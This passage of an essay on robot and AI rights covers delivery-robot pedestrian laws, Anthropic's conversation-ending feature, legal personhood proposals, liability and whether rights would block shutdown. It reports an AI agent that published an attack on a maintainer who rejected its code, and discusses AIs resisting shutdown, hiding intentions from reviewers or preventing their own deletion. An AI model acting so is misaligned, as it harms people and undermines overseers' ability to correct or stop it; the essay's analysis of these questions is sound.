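The police cited Marvin for disorderly conduct, not for violating the robot's rights as a pedestrian. Many accounts of the arrest give the latter impression by mentioning that Pennsylvania classes robots as pedestrians. Act 106 contains no offence of blocking a robot. Its penalties are for companies that break the operating rules and people who run robots without authorisation. If anything, the Act favoured Marvin, since Avride had to make its robot yield to her or go around her. The original report of criminal mischief did not fit the incident, because there is no suggestion that she damaged anything.

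Pennsylvania's general offence of disorderly conduct covers fighting, unreasonable noise, obscene language and creating a hazardous or physically offensive condition that serves no legitimate purpose. Standing silently in front of a robot does not obviously fit any of these. If the notice is based on that offence, Marvin could reasonably argue that protest is a legitimate purpose. She plans to rely on the First Amendment, but that defence may be harder to win because American courts often let police enforce neutral rules on obstruction against protesters.

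The police reportedly cited her for interrupting a business activity. They could have given the same reason if she had blocked a man pushing a food trolley. A court could therefore convict or acquit her without deciding whether the robot had any rights.

Some weeks later, Marvin was still waiting for a hearing date, according to HeadTopics' *Carolyn Marvin*, and no outcome appears to have been reported since. She has continued to block robots. A week after the arrest, *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) reported that the city's robots would start delivering for two more food companies.

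### Do the robots hold these rights?

On Twitter, Gunkel and Gellers have cited Virginia's 2017 law to argue that "we already have robots with legal rights". Their best evidence is the law's wording. The legislature wrote that the device itself has the rights of a pedestrian, when it could have written only that companies may operate such devices.

But legislatures seem to use the two forms interchangeably. In Washington, D.C., one short section, D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, provides both that a permit holder "may operate" a robot and that the robot has "the same obligations and rights-of-way as a pedestrian", except that it must yield to traffic. PennDOT's guidance for companies, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, describes robots as "afforded the same rights" as pedestrians, although Pennsylvania's Act 106 addresses its operating rules to companies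 and their staff. The drafters may have found it easier to write about the robot than about the company operating it.

Basbøll makes this case in detail for Virginia. Besides the rules on identification and insurance, he cites the law's definition of an operator as the company or agent that controls or monitors the robot, and a clause that makes anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime criminally liable. When a reader asked what would happen if a robot lost contact with its operator but kept driving, Basbøll answered that the operator would still be responsible for any accident and that other people would still have to treat the robot like a pedestrian. He also compared the robot to a queen in chess, which we might say has made an illegal move even though only the player can break the rules.

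A driver has to stop for a robot at a crossing without knowing who operates it, just as a driver has to avoid hitting a parked car without knowing who owns it. Gunkel could reply that the duty to stop therefore seems to be owed to the robot, but this is not a strong argument, because nobody concludes that the duty to avoid the parked car is owed to the car.

Other states' laws mostly support Basbøll. In Iowa the operator must ensure that the robot does not obstruct pedestrians, and a person, not the robot, commits the offence if the rule is broken (Iowa Legislature). A Utah bill, *Personal Delivery Devices* (2018), would have given robots a pedestrian's rights and obligations while making a company responsible for them. A Kentucky bill of 2026, as introduced, would give a robot all the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian or cyclist, but would excuse it from duties that placed "an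 unreasonable burden" on its operation (Kentucky Legislature). Pedestrians have no such excuse for ignoring a red light, so the exception makes much more sense as a concession to the company that runs the robot.

Under both the will and interest theories of rights, an Avride robot has no right against a driver who hits it, because Avride can choose whether to complain, and Avride and its customers benefit from the driver's duty.

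These statutes do more than grant permissions. In Hohfeld's terms, Avride has a liberty to send robots along the pavement and a claim that drivers stop for them at crossings. It has less protection against people on foot, because Act 106 does not require them to make way. Marvin's position resembles that of Kurki's neighbour, who may put up a fence even though it spoils the view. What Marvin did is unlawful only if some other rule forbids it, and the police chose disorderly conduct.

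Gunkel's own claim is more modest than the slogan on Twitter. He accepts that Virginia's legislators did not try to settle the moral standing of robots, and uses their law to show that rights need not be human rights. Basbøll replies that animals and corporations already showed this. After a long exchange, Basbøll concluded that Gunkel and Gellers did not want to say that the robots had rights "in any straightforward sense". Queen Mary University of London lists these statutes in a catalogue of laws on "the rights of machines". The catalogue also includes a 2024 Utah law that denies legal personhood to AI, so inclusion is not evidence that a law gives machines rights.

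Marvin's case is unlikely to test Basbøll's prediction about how courts would treat a robot's lawsuit, because the charge against her does not depend on the robot's status.

### A company rule for software

None of these laws protects a chatbot from insults, and verbally abusing one is usually not a crime. Companies can set their own rules, however. In August 2025, Anthropic let its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat service when a user was persistently abusive or kept asking for seriously harmful material.

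Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status but wanted to take easy precautions in case the model had some form of welfare. It also cited its pre-release tests, in which Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Apparent distress is weak evidence of feeling in a model that has learned to imitate people, but Anthropic's argument requires only a small chance that the distress is real, because the precaution is so easy to take.

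Letting Claude end conversations has little downside because the restrictions are tight. Claude may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic told it not to end a conversation if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in the ended conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message. A determined abuser would lose only a few seconds, so the rule lets the model leave a conversation but does little to stop abuse.

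Anthropic described Claude's ability to end abusive conversations as an experiment. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 still listed this ability among the steps the company had taken because Claude might have moral status. Claude cannot enforce it, and no law prevents Anthropic from withdrawing it. But Anthropic adopted it at least partly for Claude's sake, whereas the property laws that protect delivery robots and the statutes that classify them as pedestrians were not made for the robots' sake.

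## Should robots become legal persons?

A legislature could make robots legal persons, though laws that class delivery robots as pedestrians do not. Companies, rivers and gods are already legal persons, and the list keeps growing. In early 2026, according to Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea*, a Māori politician introduced a bill to recognise whales as persons in New Zealand, and a coalition of Indigenous tribes granted personhood to the Colorado River.

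### Companies, rivers and gods

A company becomes a legal person when its founders register it with the state, which can also dissolve it. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its directors make decisions on its behalf. If it cannot pay its debts, its shareholders normally lose only the money they put in. This "limited liability" encourages people to invest in risky ventures.

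New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to settle claims that local Māori tribes had pursued since the nineteenth century. The river has the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, and it owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the government. Two guardians act for it, one nominated by the government and one by the tribes.

Indian courts recognised Hindu deities as legal persons largely because the land that worshippers gave to a temple's god needed an owner who would not die or sell it. The courts held that the deity, embodied in the temple's idol, owns the land and a human manager looks after it. If the manager abuses the position, somebody else can sue on the deity's behalf. In 2019 India's Supreme Court decided a dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya in favour of the god Ram, who was a party to the case.

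Personhood can bring liabilities as well as protection. When a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges a legal person in 2017, the state government appealed, partly because it feared that flood victims would sue the river and expect its official guardians to pay. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

Lima and colleagues point out that legal personhood is divisible, since some persons have rights that others lack. A child can own a house but cannot vote. An Indian deity can own land, but in 2018 a judge on India's Supreme Court rejected the idea that this also gave it constitutional rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which consists mainly of owning property, making contracts and going to court, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the vote and free speech. American companies do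 not fit neatly into either category, because the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects their political speech. If a legislature gave robots only thin personhood, the courts might still grant them further rights.

A robot might hold even fewer rights, perhaps only a claim-right against people who smash it, which a guardian would enforce in court. In Kurki's terms, it would be a passive legal person, unable to buy anything, sign anything or owe anybody money. If it could not own property, including money, a court might have to put any damages the robot won in a trust.

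Most real proposals would let machines own property, trade or pay compensation, but say little about protecting them from harm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this makes the older examples misleading. His point, as Twyman reports it in *I Think, Therefore I Am*, is that AI agents can actually make decisions, unlike rivers and Hindu gods. The Whanganui River, for example, can act only through its guardians.

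### Electronic persons and a robot citizen

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the Parliament's aim was to make sure that victims could claim compensation when no human was specifically at fault, not to protect robots. Suppose a care robot keeps learning after its sale, develops a new way of lifting patients and breaks a man's hip. The manufacturer may have tested it properly and the care home may have used it correctly. If the robot were a legal person with its own money, the man could sue it.

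Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes their conclusion that legal personality for a robot would be "inappropriate whatever the legal status model". They argued that a robot modelled on a natural person would acquire human rights, while a robot modelled on a company would need humans behind it to direct it, which would defeat the purpose. The second argument is weaker, because a legislature could write new rules for a company without directors. But the signatories seem to have prevailed. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality and that changes to the law should start from that premise. The EU later extended manufacturers' liability for defective products to cover software.

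In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that the humanoid robot Sophia was now a citizen. The government does not appear to have explained what rights or duties Sophia received. Critics pointed out that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, a requirement nobody applied to Sophia. Sophia's maker, Hanson Robotics, continued to own the robot and switch it off, which it could hardly have done if Sophia had become a citizen in any serious sense. The announcement therefore looks more like publicity than a change in the law.

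### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina's government has made the most serious attempt so far. On 3 June 2026, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times that Argentina would create the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would own and run. It could have human shareholders but would not need them. According to a column by Steven Boykey Sidley in Daily Maverick, Milei presented it as the successor to the limited liability company, which he traced to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. He also promised low corporate taxes and no regulation of AI.

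Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would hand AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. When a company breaks the law, a court can send its executives to prison, but prison means nothing to a machine. Milei associated the Dutch East India Company with Amsterdam, which it helped to make rich, but Harari pointed to Batavia, now Jakarta, where the company governed people for its own profit. He warned that a country full of non-human corporations might become an "AI-state".

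Milei answered that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern. The authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets, disable it or dissolve it.

The bill he sent to Congress is much more modest than his article. It provides for an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary operations. But a human administrator must oversee the company, and the company must pay for any damage its AI causes, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that it needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. If the company could not pay a victim, the promoter's own house and savings would be at risk, so the bill gives the promoter less protection than an ordinary company would.

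Under this bill too, the legal person is the company, not the AI that runs it. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. One corporate lawyer told CNA that merely mentioning AI in the law might attract investors, and that she had received more than a dozen enquiries. The government admitted that no company had yet committed to investing because of the bill.

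The Senate took up the bill in June (Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026), and a committee heard from experts in August (La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). The bill was still in committee in late September, according to El País' *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, and does not appear to have become law since. Oscar Soria, co-founder of a think tank called The Common Initiative, told El País that personhood for an autonomous AI might be humanity's last idea. His warning is a fair response to Milei's article, but it is exaggerated as a response to the bill, which keeps a human in charge.

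An AI might be able to gain control of a company under existing law. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a loophole that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern found in American company law. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow the decisions of a piece of software, and then resigns as its only member. In some states the company may continue to exist without members, at least for a while, under the software's control. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, but if one did, the software would have acquired most of what Milei promised.

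### States that have said no

Several American states have tried to settle the question in advance. In July 2022, Idaho passed the first law denying personhood to AI, which also excludes animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 and added plants, land, weather and atmospheric gases. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, legislators in both states seem to have believed that giving personhood to nonhumans would dilute the rights of humans.

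Cody Maynard, a Republican in Oklahoma's House of Representatives, was more worried about companies. He told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to stop the owner of a self-driving car from blaming the AI for a crash, and to keep companies responsible for what their chatbots tell children. He also mentioned people who were trying to marry their AI companions. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have considered or passed similar laws.

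Politicians from more than one party share this concern. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law that would prevent AI from counting as a person or serving as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Most voters in the June 2026 poll wanted AI to remain a tool, so they would probably approve of the proposal.

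No court has ordered AI personhood, but Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of it to arrive eventually, because lawyers reason by analogy and can point to the rights of business corporations. A statute banning AI personhood can stop a judge from following that analogy.

These laws do less than their sponsors hope. If a self-driving car hits someone, a rule that the AI is not a person does not make the company liable. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care, and the victim may then get nothing. The European Parliament wanted to fill that gap. The laws probably would not close Bayern's loophole either, because the legal person in that case is an ordinary company. They also would not prevent a state from banning robot abuse.

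### Who pays when a robot person causes harm?

Maynard and Camuel's main worry, shared by most academic critics, is that a robot person would absorb blame that belongs to its maker or owner. In 2017, Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that legislatures could make robots legal persons but should not. They thought a legal person is useful only if others can hold it to account. A robot might have no assets to seize and no fear of punishment, while the people who profited from it would be protected from liability.

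Suppose an operator has 100 delivery robots and $10 million to run them. One robot knocks down a pedestrian and causes $2 million of harm. The table shows how much the pedestrian would receive if the operator keeps all the robots in one company, divides them among 20 companies, or makes each robot a legal person with its own small fund.

| Arrangement | Funds she can claim from | She receives | She bears |
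|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 robots | $10,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| 20 companies with 5 robots each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 100 robot persons | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |

The operator invests the same amount in the business each time, but in the last case the victim bears 95% of the loss.

The split also makes accidents more likely. Suppose a better sensor costs $500 a year per robot and lowers the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents an average of $2,000 of harm per robot each year, so it is well worth buying. With one company, the operator would save that $2,000. With 100 robot persons, each accident costs the operator at most $100,000, so the sensor saves an average of only $100 per robot each year and the operator leaves it out.

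Business owners can already use companies to shield their own assets from liability. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner, William Carlton, split his cabs among ten companies, two to each, and insured each cab for the legal minimum of $10,000. One of the cabs severely injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. In 1966 the state's highest court held that Walkovszky could not collect from Carlton personally merely because the company that owned the cab had too little money. Robot personhood might therefore seem to add nothing to the protection owners already have.

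Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, explains that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so owners can split their business much more finely than Carlton did, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital then does little good, and even entities with a few units each keep most of the liability shield, as the 20 companies in the table do.

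Zucca is also concerned that many entities may run on the same model. If a faulty software update makes all 100 robots injure someone on the same day, the harm comes to $200 million, and the operator's $10 million covers only 5% of it. Putting the robots back into one company would not help. Only the model's developer could have prevented the defect, but Zucca calculates that under present rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

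Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale think robot rights should be compared with corporate rights, not human rights. In their view, corporate rights have mainly given capital more influence over politics and law at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They also argue that talk of robot rights distracts from harms to people.

Their comparison fits Milei's corporation well, since it would own property and its profits would go to somebody. It is less convincing when applied to a robot whose only right is not to be smashed. Such a robot could not own shares, fund a campaign or shelter anybody's assets. But its guardian might well be the company that made it, which would then gain the power to sue in the robot's name as well as its own.

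Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a neurointensive care specialist and bioethicist, calls the danger "responsibility laundering". It gives the example of an AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a code library, because he had rejected its contribution. The human responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own, with little oversight. People can already make that excuse without robots being legal persons, but personhood would give it legal force, because Shambaugh's complaint would then be against the agent.

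### Insurance, capital and the reach of the law

Defenders of robot personhood can answer that the pedestrian's problem is a lack of money, which a law could fix. If every robot had to carry $2 million of insurance, she would get full compensation under all three arrangements. Insurance could also restore the incentive to buy the sensor. A fair premium would be about $4,000 a year for a robot without the sensor and $2,000 with it, so the operator would spend $500 to save $2,000. But the $100,000 of insurance that Virginia requires from operators of delivery robots would cover only a twentieth of her loss.

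This answer works for separate accidents but not for a shared defect. Insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming in the same year. Zucca considers an insurance rule that requires a firm to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability, meaning all but the worst year in 200. A faulty update expected once in 500 years could fall outside that limit. The insurer could then obey the rule without setting aside anything for such an update, and would gain little by making the update safer.

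Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with proper care. Courts would have to add together the entities that one owner controls, so that the owner gained nothing by splitting them. Developers would have to be liable for defects in their models and hold capital to pay for them. Zucca compares a developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them. Such a bank typically has to keep at least 5% of the risk, whereas the developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that the robots' operators could not pay.

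These rules would remove most of the shield, and it is hard to see what the robot's personhood would then add. Car owners already have to carry insurance, although cars are not legal persons. A compensation fund for people injured by robots when no human is at fault would not require robots to be legal persons either.

Milei's other argument, that personhood brings machines under the law, does not depend on money. Sidley distrusts Milei's enthusiasm for deregulation but accepts this argument. He writes that an unnamed agent that empties a bank account is like a ghost, because there is nobody to summon, fine or shut down. For him, the purpose of personhood would be to control machines rather than to give them rights.

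A state could achieve much of what legal personhood is meant to achieve by requiring every AI agent to carry an identity number linked to a responsible human, much as delivery robots must display their operator's details. The iProfesional legal column *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* similarly argues that in Argentina, greater autonomy for AI should increase the duty of a company's managers to document and check its decisions. Personhood would help only where no responsible human could be found, and even then a fine would deter the agent only if it cared about losing money.

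One of Sidley's examples also supports the critics. The technology investor Dave Blundin says that a large asset manager has an AI adviser that is 99.9% accurate, but cannot offer it to Americans for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1%. Making the adviser a legal person could solve the company's problem only by leaving clients who received bad advice with a poorer defendant to sue.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving contract and property rights to future AI systems that can pursue long-term plans and want things humans do not want. If the law lets such systems own nothing, they have little to lose from a fight. Contract and property rights would allow them to trade repeatedly with humans, which would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. The argument does not apply to a delivery robot, which has no plans of its own. Even with a machine that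 has such plans, trade would probably keep the peace only while humans had something the machine needed.

*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights from sentience, but it presents AI rights as a counterweight to the power of the companies that control AI, the opposite of what Birhane fears. Which view is correct would depend largely on who enforced the rights. A home robot's right not to disclose a family's data would restrain its manufacturer if an independent guardian could go to court, but not if the manufacturer acted for the robot.

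### Would rights stop people from switching robots off?

A company is a person because the state makes it one, and the state can dissolve it. Lawyers call human beings natural persons because the law recognises their personhood but does not create it. The law also cannot revoke their basic rights. Some critics think that making machines natural persons would be far more dangerous than giving them the kind of personhood that companies have.

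The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue against AI personhood in their unpublished manuscript *The Rights Monster*. Hoel (2026) cites it in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* for the claim that granting AI the rights of natural persons would rapidly lead to human disempowerment. This might happen through voting, for example. A company can copy software in minutes, so if every copy had a vote, the copies could soon outnumber human voters.

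The title echoes Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more happiness from resources than people do that a utilitarian would have to give it all of them. Hoel fears that an AI that believed it was conscious might regard itself as a utility monster and decide that it was right to sacrifice humanity.

Hoel wants engineers to prevent this by building AI that no plausible theory of consciousness could count as conscious. His model is a lookup table, a gigantic list that pairs every possible input with an output. It has almost no inner workings, so most theories would have nothing to apply to. Engineers could make real systems more like a lookup table, or break up their processing so that no unified experience seems possible. An AI that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist shutdown, although he admits it might resist for the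 sake of others.

This is close to Bryson's policy of building only machines that clearly lack moral standing, and it would avoid many of the dilemmas about debatable persons. But it has two gaps as a safeguard against disempowerment. A machine with a goal might resist being switched off because it could not achieve the goal afterwards, whatever it believed about its own feelings. And a proof that AI is not conscious would not affect Milei's corporation, because nobody thinks companies are conscious.

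The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, Harari and Microsoft's AI head Mustafa Suleyman have warned that AI rights could prevent humans from turning off a dangerous system. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Tegmark coordinated, says that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design them to deserve it (*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*).

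Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that even natural personhood would allow an off-switch. They do not think any present system qualifies as a person, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that would. Their argument depends on the difference between pausing a system and deleting it:

1. An AI that was a natural person would probably have a fundamental right to continue existing, comparable to the human right to life.
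2. Deleting the AI would violate this right. Switching it off while saving its software and memory would not, because it could later resume where it stopped.
3. Switching it off would restrict only its liberty, which is a lesser right.
4. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine and the involuntary commitment of dangerous patients, provided that it follows a fair procedure.

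A pause might even be easier to justify than quarantine. A suspended robot would notice nothing and would not age, so it would avoid the boredom and lost weeks of life that people suffer in quarantine.

Alexander and Simon also sketch a procedure for suspending an AI. A trusted monitoring system that is not itself a legal person would detect signs of danger and suspend the AI immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with an agent representing the suspended AI. If the board upheld the suspension, it would have to review it regularly, and the government might have to show each time that no new technique could make the AI safe. Without these reviews, a suspension could last forever and amount to deletion.

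They think this might make shutdown easier in practice, because an AI has more reason to resist if it expects humans to delete it than if it trusts them to switch it back on. That is plausible only if the AI believes the promise and cares more about surviving than about whatever it was doing when the board suspended it.

The legal argument refutes the claim that rights would make an off-switch impossible, but the practical worry is harder to answer. Alexander and Simon would let the authorities act on a prediction that an AI will become dangerous, which they acknowledge may be the most controversial part of their scheme. Courts sometimes allow preventive detention of humans, but a judge who demanded strong evidence might release an AI that was hiding its intentions. The most dangerous AIs might never reach court, since Alexander and Simon would probably deny personhood to any AI that nobody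 could make safe. Their owners could lawfully delete them, but the AIs might be able to prevent it.

Most people switch off a robot because they have finished using it or want a newer one, not because they are afraid of it. If the robot were a legal person, public safety would not justify suspending it for those reasons, and its right to continue existing would forbid the owner to scrap it. The owner in Schwitzgebel and Garza's example could no longer delete his robot to save $10 a month, so somebody would have to keep paying for its electricity, or at least for storing its memory.

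## Does concern for robots take concern away from people?

Keeping an unwanted robot in existence would cost money that could otherwise go to people. Critics of robot rights think robots start competing with people for resources much earlier, when philosophers, lawyers and journalists spend time on the subject. Birhane and van Dijk make this case forcefully, but they combine it with other claims that do not depend on it. For example, someone might agree with them that a robot could never hold a right and still think that arguing about robot rights does no harm.

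### Tools we think with

Birhane and van Dijk base their view of robots on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts from how people experience the world. On this view, a person is a living body with habits and skills, rather than a mind that inspects the world from outside. She mostly notices things as opportunities to act, so a skateboarder and a homeless person see a park bench differently.

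Tools become part of human activity. Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter works through the hammer without attending to it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the example of a blind person who feels the street at the tip of her cane rather than the cane in her hand. Birhane and van Dijk think that a robot, however complicated, is a tool of the same kind. It "mediates" human life, which means that people perceive and act through it. In their view, asking what rights a robot has mistakes part of our own activity for somebody else. This is why they say that nobody can even deny a robot its rights, since it is not the kind of thing that could have any.

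In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, Birhane and van Dijk also explain how they think the mistake arises. People have always compared themselves with the latest technology. The ancient Greeks compared memory with a wax tablet, later writers compared it with a camera, and after the Second World War people described the mind as a computer. Once we have described ourselves as machines, it seems obvious that a machine could be like us. They accept that robot rights make sense in principle if a human being really is just a complex physical system, but they reject that premise.

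Someone who believes in machine minds can answer that a comparison drawn from technology may still be correct, as it is when we call the heart a pump. She can add that a guide dog mediates a blind person's life at least as much as a cane does, yet starving the dog would wrong it. Birhane and van Dijk would presumably agree, since they count animals among the beings that can be granted or denied rights. So something can be a person's tool and also a moral patient. The dog differs from the cane because it is alive and has experiences, so the dispute about robots again depends on whether a machine could have experiences.

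Birhane and van Dijk doubt that a robot will ever be more than a tool that extends what a person can do, as a cane does. That is a prediction about what engineers can build, and it does not follow from the fact that robots are artefacts. Their description would not fit an android like Putnam's Oscar well, since he grew up among people and pursued plans of his own. It is much more convincing for the robots now on sale. A delivery robot extends what its operator can do and has no projects of its own that could conflict with the operator's.

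The embodied view seems similar to Coeckelbergh's relational approach, since on both views we should understand a robot through its place in human life. But Coeckelbergh thinks seeing a robot as a companion can be as valid as seeing it as a machine, whereas Birhane and van Dijk think people and their tools are closely connected but not on equal terms. They think a social robot has no more affection for people than an espresso machine does, even though people may love either.

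They do accept that we should take care of artefacts, because this shows respect for the people who made them or gave them to us. This indirect duty could justify some protection.

### The comparison with slaves and women

In a 2015 chapter about care robots, Gunkel quoted a list of groups that humans have defined as less than human, including slaves, women, "other races", children and foreigners. He argued that people have often excluded each other with the same reasoning they now use to exclude machines. Coeckelbergh had made a similar comparison in 2010, when he wrote that "we have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals" and then considered whether robots might be next.

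Birhane and van Dijk find these comparisons demeaning. They object to Coeckelbergh's "we", which seems to refer to Western white men who freed everyone else, when enslaved people and women did much of the work of freeing themselves. Robots have never campaigned for rights, so any rights they gained would be given to them by people in power. Including robots in the same story makes it look as though the earlier groups were given their rights too.

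They also argue that comparing robots to enslaved people gets dehumanisation backwards. A slave owner wrongs a person by using her as an instrument, but a robot is an instrument. We recognise dehumanisation partly by seeing a person treated like a machine. In their view, listing robots beside enslaved people degrades the people without raising the status of the robots.

Gunkel could reply that he does not equate robot rights with human rights, so he can include women and robots in one history without claiming that they deserve the same treatment. He is comparing the people who excluded others, who were confident about who counted and were wrong. Christopher Stone made a similar point when he proposed rights for trees, and he clearly was not equating women with trees.

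The philosopher Daniel Estrada wants people to take the social standing of artificial agents seriously, but he follows the advice of Anthony Nocella, a scholar of animal advocacy, to avoid comparing one group's suffering with another's. *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2020) discusses the campaigns in which an animal rights group asked whether animals were "the new slaves". The anti-racist writer Tim Wise criticised the group for failing to understand what this comparison means to black people, whom racists have long described as animals. Estrada compares only the tactic of sorting agents into types and giving one type power over the rest.

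These replies show that Gunkel is not saying women resemble robots, but his argument is still weak. Men who denied women the vote had plenty of evidence that women could think and choose, including what women themselves told them. We have no similar evidence about Pepper. A history of wrongful exclusion is a good reason to check our reasons for excluding anything, but it does not show that those reasons are wrong in a particular case, since the same argument would then support rights for toasters.

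Gunkel also doesn't need the comparison. He takes no position on whether any robot should have rights, so he only needs to show that people have been too confident before. He could do that with octopuses and crabs, whose capacity to suffer many people once dismissed, without giving any human group reason to feel insulted.

### Bryson's servants

Joanna Bryson worked on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s. Although it did not function at all, well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. She wrote a paper about the experience called "Just an Artifact", but neither it nor a second version under another title attracted much attention, according to Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*. For her third attempt, she chose a title that people would notice.

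In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) says she means that robots should be "servants you own", not people we own. She thinks that having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She therefore thinks it would be wrong to let people believe that their robots are persons.

Bryson's main worry is that people will waste their limited time and attention for relationships on robots. An owner who spends the evening with a robot cannot spend it with friends. A robot is also temptingly easy company, because its owner can delete an embarrassing event from its memory or switch it off when she gets bored. Bryson suggests that radio, television and computer games have each absorbed more of people's desire to socialise, and that this may explain the decline in American community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam documented.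 She offers this as the simplest explanation, but does not test it against others.

She also admits that becoming attached to a robot might sometimes do more good than harm. Isolated old people are healthier when they have a dog, and some might benefit from a robot in the same way. This concession makes the harm depend on what the owner would otherwise be doing. A teenager who stops seeing his friends because he prefers a machine has lost their company, but a care home resident who sleeps beside her Paro probably has nobody else to talk to at night.

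Bryson thinks the solution lies mostly with manufacturers, who have a duty to build robots to which owners owe nothing. A robot should not suffer, and it should not look human if possible. Its body should be mass-produced, and a wireless network should continuously copy its memory to another site. Nobody would then have to hesitate between saving a robot and saving a human from a burning building, because the robot's memory could be restored to a new body. Bryson (2015) gives a political reason for the same policy in *clones should not be slaves*. People will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture anything it would be wrong to own.

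Bryson's view still allows some protection. She thinks we should treat a robot that is a unique work of art as we treat other works of art, and that owners should observe whatever standards of decency apply to artefacts in general. She would presumably reject Mamak's ban, which singles out life-like robots, but she could accept a rule against smashing any artefact, whether a robot or a piano, in front of children.

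Birhane and van Dijk fully agree with Bryson that human welfare comes first, but they reject the word "slave" for robots. They think it concedes too much, because anyone who calls a robot a slave has already imagined it as an enslaved person. Bryson asks whether it is wrong to dehumanise something that is not human. They answer that something that was never human cannot be dehumanised.

Bryson now regrets the title. She told Imaginary Worlds that nothing could break the association between slaves and human beings, and that readers thought she was recommending cruelty to humanlike machines. Estrada replies that Bryson has apologised for the word but not for the way of thinking behind it. To show how useful servants were, Bryson had mentioned that about 30% of households in a sample of British villages had them between 1574 and 1821. Estrada points out that Bryson expects readers to imagine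 themselves as the employers. This is a fair criticism of her rhetoric, but her argument about time and money would be just as strong if she had called robots appliances.

In 2010, Bryson also took part in a retreat organised by two British research councils, which produced five "Principles of Robotics". According to Estrada, three of the principles begin by calling robots multi-use tools, products and manufactured artefacts, and another says that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. He complains that the document makes confusion about what robots are seem like the main danger of robotics. Birhane and van Dijk make much the same complaint about supporters of robot rights, so both sides have been accused of paying too much attention to the status of machines.

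### Papers, grants and policies

The accusation that debating robot rights wastes attention is more serious if real victims are being neglected. Birhane and van Dijk contrast the robot Sophia with the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Sophia has attracted philosophical debate, while the Roomba, which can map the inside of its owner's home, seems too ordinary to discuss. They say that ethicists argue about whom a self-driving car should hit in an imaginary accident but give less attention to the badly paid workers who label the images used to train it to recognise pedestrians. They are also concerned about software that hides job advertisements from poor people or directs the police towards groups they already suspect.

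Gunkel reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose theory gives every object some moral value, has called the debate about robot rights "distracting and irresponsible". In her later paper with van Dijk and Pasquale, Birhane argues that AI ethics should concentrate on limits for machines rather than on robot rights.

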